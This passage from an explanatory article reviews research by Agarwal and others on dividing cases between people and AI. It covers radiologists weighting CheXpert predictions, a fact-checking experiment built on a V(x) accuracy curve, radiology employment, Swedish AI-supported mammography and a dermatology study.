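| Right direction, no stronger than it should be | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, too strong | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The actual changes in error almost cancel out when weighted by their shares. If the radiologists reasoned correctly, error would fall by about 0.08, roughly a third of its level without the AI.

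The evidence is stronger for signal dependence neglect than for automation neglect. Some radiologists' probabilities are systematically too high or too low, and the economists repeated the analysis after correcting for this. The model in which radiologists treat the evidence as independent still fitted best, but *b* rose to 0.60 and *d* fell to 0.64, so the two weights were almost equal. The economists also did not include the procedure for estimating and comparing the models in the plan they registered before the experiment.

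### Which X-rays to leave to the AI

If radiologists misuse the AI's predictions, a hospital may do better by not always showing them. The economists calculated a delegation policy that uses the AI's probability to send each X-ray to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. The policy minimises

*m* × expected loss from errors + cost of the radiologist's time

*m* is the cost of a missed diagnosis in dollars. The economists inferred from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm counts for about half as much. A reading costs $10, about what the experiment paid per patient, and the AI is free. The economists did not know the value of *m*, so they tried a wide range.

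For airspace opacity, the AI handles nearly all cases when a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. At $100, a radiologist's $10 reading has to prevent the equivalent of one missed diagnosis in every ten patients to cover its cost. When a missed diagnosis is extremely costly, radiologists take part in 51 per cent of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The policy with the fewest errors also saves $4.90 per patient compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray unaided.

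Radiologists rarely work with the AI under this policy because the AI alone does even better in the cases where its prediction helps them most, and seeing the prediction does not save them time. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI. Even then, if a missed diagnosis costs $10,000, 21 per cent of cases would go to the AI alone because the radiologist would reach the same decision.

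*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) offers some support from a different method. It uses data from the 159 radiologists who saw each patient once to compute a policy for choosing among the same three options. When human time was treated as free, sorting the cases among the options raised the diagnostic score by 0.025, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the best single option. As human time became more expensive, the policy shifted to using the AI alone.

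Agarwal and his coauthors did the calculation for one condition at a time. In practice, a radiologist who opens an X-ray to check for one condition can look for others with little extra effort, which makes leaving the whole image to the AI less attractive. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they received only the cases that were difficult for the AI.

### Newer algorithms and rare diseases

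CheXpert dates from 2019, and a more accurate AI could change these results. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), which Agarwal co-wrote, analysed readings by 140 of the radiologists for 15 findings. When the AI's probability was within 20 percentage points of the specialists' average, seeing it reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When the AI was off by more than 80 points, which was rare, their error rose by 17 points. An AI that made fewer large mistakes should therefore do less harm.

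It is less certain whether a better AI would make collaboration worthwhile. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) studied this mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, assuming that people treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own. If the two overlap little, even a weak AI improves people's decisions. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, but a stronger one improves them. With high overlap, the person alone does best until the AI is good enough to do better alone, so helping a person is never the best use of the AI. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually does best as it improves, unless people learn to use it better.

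A newer algorithm, CheXzero, has done well against radiologists, including on uncommon diseases, where some researchers expected radiologists to keep an advantage because an AI has few examples to learn from. CheXzero learned from X-rays and their written reports, so nobody had to label each disease. In *Comparative Advantage of Humans versus AI in the Long Tail*, Agarwal, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared its predictions with the experiment's unaided readings. They measured how often the algorithm and the radiologists each ranked two patients in the same order as the specialist panel. Across 79 conditions, CheXzero scored 0.67 on average and the radiologists 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. CheXpert could assess only 12 of these conditions, and those 12 made up less than 60 per cent of all positive findings.

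For 45 of the 79 conditions, the panel gave no patient a probability above 50 per cent, so the comparison for these conditions is about ranking degrees of suspicion, not recognising clear cases. A hospital would also have to decide how high a score should be before anyone acts on it, which is difficult for rare diseases. The study strengthens the case for using AI alone on some X-rays, but it did not test whether radiologists make better use of a newer AI's predictions.

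### Practice and real hospitals

The radiologists knew that they were reading past cases, and their decisions affected no patients. They had only a short introduction to the AI. About 60 per cent had used AI tools in radiology before, but Yu and colleagues found that this experience did not reliably predict who benefited from the AI. They could not test whether radiologists improved with more cases.

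Evidence from a hospital system suggests that radiologists' behaviour does change over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists and about 117,000 CT scans after an American hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12 per cent. Patients' death rates stayed about the same, while each radiologist came to read nearly twice as many of these scans per month.

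The radiologists may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have come to rely on it too much. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues could not tell which, and they have yet to estimate the AI's effect on diagnostic skill. The belief model suggests that more trust would not be enough. In the pneumonia example, a radiologist who gave the AI's evidence full weight but still treated it as independent of their own would answer 50 per cent instead of 30, further from the correct 17. Radiologists would also have to learn from practice when the AI's evidence duplicates what they have already seen.

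### Which radiologists benefit

In the experiment, 48 per cent of the radiologists improved with the AI. Yu and colleagues found no reliable way to identify them in advance, which a hospital would need to do to give the AI only to them. Years of experience did not predict who improved, nor did specialising in chest radiology or accuracy without the AI.

A radiologist who happens to do badly on a few unaided cases will seem weak, and will then seem to improve with the AI when their luck returns to normal. When Yu and her coauthors measured skill and improvement on the same patients, weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more accuracy from the AI. The pattern was no longer statistically significant when they used different patients for the two measurements.

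Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, returned to the question with data from all 227 radiologists. In an earlier experiment, he and his coauthors had asked members of the public to judge whether people in photographs were over 21. Participants who were less accurate on their own gained more from AI. Among participants of similar ability, those whose confidence was close to their accuracy also gained more. Martin looked for the same pattern among radiologists, again measuring skill and improvement on different patients.

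In the November 2026 version, he measured accuracy by how often radiologists' probability estimates fell on the same side of 50 per cent as the specialists'. Accuracy across 15 findings rose from 90.1 per cent without the AI to 90.6 per cent with it. These figures are high partly because most findings are absent in most patients. Radiologists who were one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 percentage points more from the AI than others with equally realistic confidence. Those whose confidence was one standard deviation closer to their accuracy gained 0.49 points more than equally accurate radiologists.

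Confidence did not predict improvement when Martin considered it alone. The pattern was also not statistically significant in the group of 140 radiologists he selected to resemble Yu and her coauthors' sample, and he did not register the analysis in advance. His result therefore justifies studying self-knowledge further, but hospitals cannot yet rely on it to choose who should use the AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, points to a possible mechanism. Participants tended to give the AI more weight when they thought it more accurate, and less when they were more confident in their own initial judgement.

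## When to automate, when to ask a person: the fact-checking study and his position

The radiology delegation policy had three arrangements to choose from, but a designer has many more. An AI tool could show people its exact probability or only a coloured warning, show predictions on some cases and hide them on others, and take over any range of cases. Each choice may also change how hard people work and how they interpret the cases they still receive. Because nobody could test every combination, Agarwal and colleagues used *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (revised August 2026) to look for a single measurement from which they could calculate the best rule. They tried this approach on fact-checking, where people classify statements as true or false.

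### What V(x) measures

The method requires calibrated predictions: for example, 70 per cent of the statements that the AI rates 70 per cent likely to be true must be true. V(x) is the share of cases that people classify correctly when they see a calibrated AI probability of *x*. If people see "70 per cent" on 1,000 statements and classify 690 of them correctly, V(0.7) is 0.69.

A researcher can estimate the whole curve by showing people the AI's probability on many cases. To use the curve to predict the results of other policies, the researcher has to assume that people's accuracy at a given *x* does not depend on the rest of the policy. Suppose a designer mixes equal numbers of statements that the AI rates at 50 per cent and at 90 per cent, and tells people that each has a 70 per cent chance of being true. The assumption implies that people do as well on this mixture as on statements that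 the AI rates at 70 per cent. It also implies that wording does not matter, as long as it conveys the same probability.

People can reason badly, or make less effort when the AI is confident, without violating the assumption, provided that these habits depend only on *x*. The assumption fails when people and the AI rely on the same evidence. A person who knows exactly what the AI knows would get every answer right on an equal mix of statements the AI is certain are true and statements it is certain are false. The same person would be right only half the time on statements that leave the AI undecided, even though the average probability is 50 per cent in both cases. In the fact-checking experiment the overlap was small. The correlation between people's unaided answers and the AI's was 0.13 among true statements and 0.20 among false ones.

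### From the curve to a rule

An AI working alone calls a statement true if *x* is above 0.5 and false if it is below, so it is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). The designer compares this with V(x) and gives the case to whichever does better. The paper's estimates for three values of *x* show how this works:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of people who see the probability | Who should decide |
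|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

The AI does better alone when the probability it assigns is below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent. The best policy is to automate those cases and give people the rest.

How much the designer should tell people about the cases they receive depends on the shape of V. If V is convex, a straight line between any two points on the curve never falls below it. Giving people less precise probabilities then never helps, so the designer should disclose the AI's probability in full. Suppose people must decide 100 statements, 42 that the AI rates at 24 per cent and 58 that it rates at 81 per cent. If they see each statement's probability, they get about 76 right (73 per cent of 42 plus 79 per cent of 58). If they learn only the average, 57 per cent, they get 64 right.

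Convexity is not guaranteed, because people may stop trying when the AI reports high confidence, and a less precise signal may keep them working. Agarwal and his coauthors cite a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters were more accurate with a less precise AI.

### The experiment

In July 2024, 1,501 American adults on Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, judged 30 statements each. The statements came from FEVEROUS, a database of claims that some annotators wrote from Wikipedia and others labelled. About 65 per cent of the statements used in the experiment were true. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, produced the probabilities without internet access. Participants could search the web, gave their answer on a slider, and then saw whether the statement was true. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and more accurate probabilities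 raised their chance of winning another $20.

They classified 73.5 per cent of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3 per cent they would have achieved by repeating the AI's answer. But they did better than the AI where its confidence was low and worse where it was high. They also spent about 40 per cent less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it gave a 50 per cent chance of being true. This drop in effort was too small to justify hiding the AI's probability, and a statistical test found no evidence against V being convex.

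Agarwal and colleagues filed their plan for the second round on 30 August 2024, after using the first round to choose five policies. In September, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each:

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest unaided | 74.8% | 74.7% |
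| People decide everything and see one of three broad AI signals | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything unaided | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions were all within 1.6 percentage points of the results. Automating the cases where the AI was confident and giving people the rest worked best, beating the AI alone by 1.6 points. Showing people the AI's probability for their cases added 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. V is nearly flat between 33 and 69 per cent, so people gain little from seeing a prediction in that range.

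An error of 1.6 points is small, but it is as large as the best policy's advantage over the AI alone. The predictions for the two automated policies were also the easiest to get right, because the AI decides more than half the statements and the economists calculated its accuracy on those instead of measuring it again. When they tested all the first-round predictions together, the errors were larger than chance would readily explain (*p* = 0.01). The method overestimated the benefit of AI help for people who decide every statement, predicting 6.2 points when the measured benefit was 3.5. Statements that are easy for the AI are probably somewhat easier for people too, which the assumption behind V(x) does not allow.

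The policy with three signals was a harder test. Participants saw a probability of 24, 57 or 81 per cent, the averages for three groups of statements. The usual method in earlier research predicts people's accuracy on each group from how they do without AI. It would have predicted accuracy of 61 per cent for the first group and 74 per cent for the third. The estimates from V(x) were 73 and 79 per cent, and participants' actual accuracy was 73 and 78 per cent.

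Automation also saved time. People spent about 45 seconds per statement when they decided everything themselves and could see the AI's probability. Under the best policy the average was 20 seconds, counting automated statements as zero seconds. Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether a designer could do better by combining people's answers with the AI's. A statistical classifier that did this reached 75.3 per cent, barely more than the best policy.

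### Why people did worse than they could have

The same classifier can be used to estimate how much accuracy people lost by combining evidence badly. When participants saw the AI's probability and made every decision themselves, they got 73.26 per cent right over the two rounds. The classifier got 75.32 per cent right using only their answers and the AI's. Participants had all of that information, so better reasoning would have cut their error rate of 26.74 per cent by at least 2.06 percentage points, or 7.7 per cent of their errors. The reduction could have been larger because they may have known other things that they failed to use.

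Participants were far too sure of themselves, and 29 per cent of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. The economists used the answers people gave without the AI's help to estimate how good their own evidence was, then measured how strongly they responded to it and to the AI's evidence. Correcting how people responded to their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, out of a possible 2.2, while correcting how they responded to the AI's would raise it by only 0.1.

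The radiologists, by contrast, had given the AI too little weight without overrating their own evidence. In the same kind of equation, where both weights should be 1, the fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own 1.6, while the radiologists gave the AI's evidence 0.26 and their own about 0.88.

The two mistakes can lead to the same answer. Suppose half of all cases are positive, the AI puts the chance for one case at 30 per cent, and a person's independent evidence points to 65 per cent. Combining these correctly gives 44 per cent, but the fact-checkers' weights and the radiologists' weights both give 58 per cent. In both studies people put too much weight on their own evidence relative to the AI's, but the studies differ on which of the two weights is wrong.

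Agarwal and his coauthors suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. Moehring similarly told Krass in an interview that radiologists learn from long practice how far to trust their own reading. Neither study tested this explanation, because neither had professionals and amateurs do the same task.

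Differences in measurement may also matter. The radiology model takes radiologists' unaided answers at face value, so overconfidence already in those answers does not show up as too much weight on their own judgment. The fact-checking study exposes this overconfidence by first converting unaided answers into calibrated probabilities. A similar correction made the radiologists' two weights almost equal, so the contrast between the two groups depends partly on this step. The fact-checkers also saw the right answer after every statement, which could have taught them how reliable the AI was, though it should also have taught them about their own mistakes.

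### Replacing GPT-4o with a stronger model

GPT-4o was out of date by the time the economists revised the paper. Because V(x) describes people and not the AI, they could keep the curve and put in the predictions of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026. They did this for 5,000 statements:

| AI model | AI alone | People decide everything with its probability | Best division of cases | Share of cases that go to people |
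|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With the newer model and web search, people still receive about one case in seven, but this raises accuracy by less than half a percentage point over the AI alone. Most of these cases lie near the edge of the range where people do better, so it hardly matters who decides them. Letting people decide every case would now lower accuracy by more than three points.

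These figures are calculations, since no participants saw GPT-5.6 Sol's predictions, and they may overstate how well people would do. The statements that still puzzle a stronger AI are probably harder for everyone than those that puzzled GPT-4o, and the old curve does not account for this. Some have no clear answer. The economists checked 20 of the model's apparent errors and found that in 12 the database's label was wrong or ambiguous. On the other hand, GPT-5.6 Sol could search the web and might have found the database itself, although its many apparent errors suggest it did not do so often.

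### Dividing the work

Agarwal argues in his published work that a designer should usually divide cases between people and AI instead of having them decide each case together. In the radiology paper, he and his colleagues limit this advice to situations where people's mistakes in using AI cannot be corrected. The fact-checking paper recommends showing people the AI's probability when society wants a person to make every decision. Three broad signals work about as well as an exact number.

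His coauthors have made related proposals. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the radiology study, and the cardiologist Eric Topol called in an editorial for clearly separate roles for AI and humans, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. Moehring sees two ways to make it worthwhile for people and AI to work together. People could be trained to reason better about probabilities, or AI tools could be trained to look for what people miss, so that the two kinds of evidence overlap less.

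Agarwal and his coauthors tested only politically neutral statements, on which participants had little reason to prefer one answer. They leave open what happens when people can question a language model or ask it to explain its answers, and suggest that such exchanges may matter most where human and AI evidence overlap.

### Hinton's forecast and radiologists' jobs

The radiology paper opens with a 2016 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, and that training new ones should stop. Ten years later the United States has about 10 per cent more radiologists, according to an estimate by the economist Christoph Herpfer, reported in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, and there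 were 7,469 open job advertisements in May 2026. Residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology in 2025, according to *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress).

Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and Agarwal's comparison of radiologists with CheXpert indicates that he was closer to the truth on that narrower question. Herpfer and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, both explain the gap by distinguishing a task from a job. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures, so a hospital that automates some image reading can use their time elsewhere. Agarwal's two papers address only the task, specifically who should judge a given case, and their results do not imply how many jobs there will be.

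For the same reason, the growth in employment is not evidence against automating some X-rays. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance schemes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so hospitals have little reason to try automation. An ageing population has also increased the demand for scans.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest outside test of dividing cases is a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening or screening with AI. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software scored each one from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10 and one read the rest, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

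In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted the cancers that screening had missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the group screened with AI and 1.76 in the group screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse. Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and the rate of false alarms was the same. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent, according to the expert panel's position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

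The trial supports using an AI's score to decide where human time should go, but it did not test automation, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It also counts against any general claim that showing people an AI's findings is useless. Sorting alone is unlikely to explain the additional cancers found, because it removed the second reader from most mammograms and added an extra reader to none. The software's marks probably helped, although a lighter workload may have too. Marks on an image show a radiologist where to look, unlike the bare probabilities in Agarwal's experiment.

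### Skin diagnosis

A study by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, compared the public with doctors. In the preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right on 10 of them. With the AI's help, their accuracy rose from 69.7 per cent to 75.8 per cent.

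Xu and his coauthors emphasise that these participants deferred to the AI even when it was wrong. But always following the AI would have given them a score of 83.3 per cent. They lost accuracy by accepting the AI's mistakes, but lost more by rejecting its correct answers. People in the fact-checking study also did worse than an AI whose prediction they could see.

The 153 primary care doctors had a harder task, naming the disease from a photograph. Their first answer was right 11.5 per cent of the time without the AI, and its help added 21.5 percentage points, a much larger gain than Agarwal found in either experiment. This is probably because the doctors knew little about these conditions and the AI was right in about 79 per cent of cases. Even with help, they were far less accurate than the AI. Wrong predictions hardly affected their accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise,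 but the doctors' accuracy without the AI was also so low that it had little room to fall.

Some participants in the study also received a written explanation from a language model along with the prediction. Among the public, these explanations raised accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. With only the prediction and its confidence level, accuracy rose by 8.6 points when the AI was right and fell by 14.6 when it was wrong. The doctors gained most without any explanation, although the differences between formats were not statistically significant for them. If an explanation can change how people respond to the same prediction, a designer would have to estimate a separate V(x) curve for each way of presenting it.
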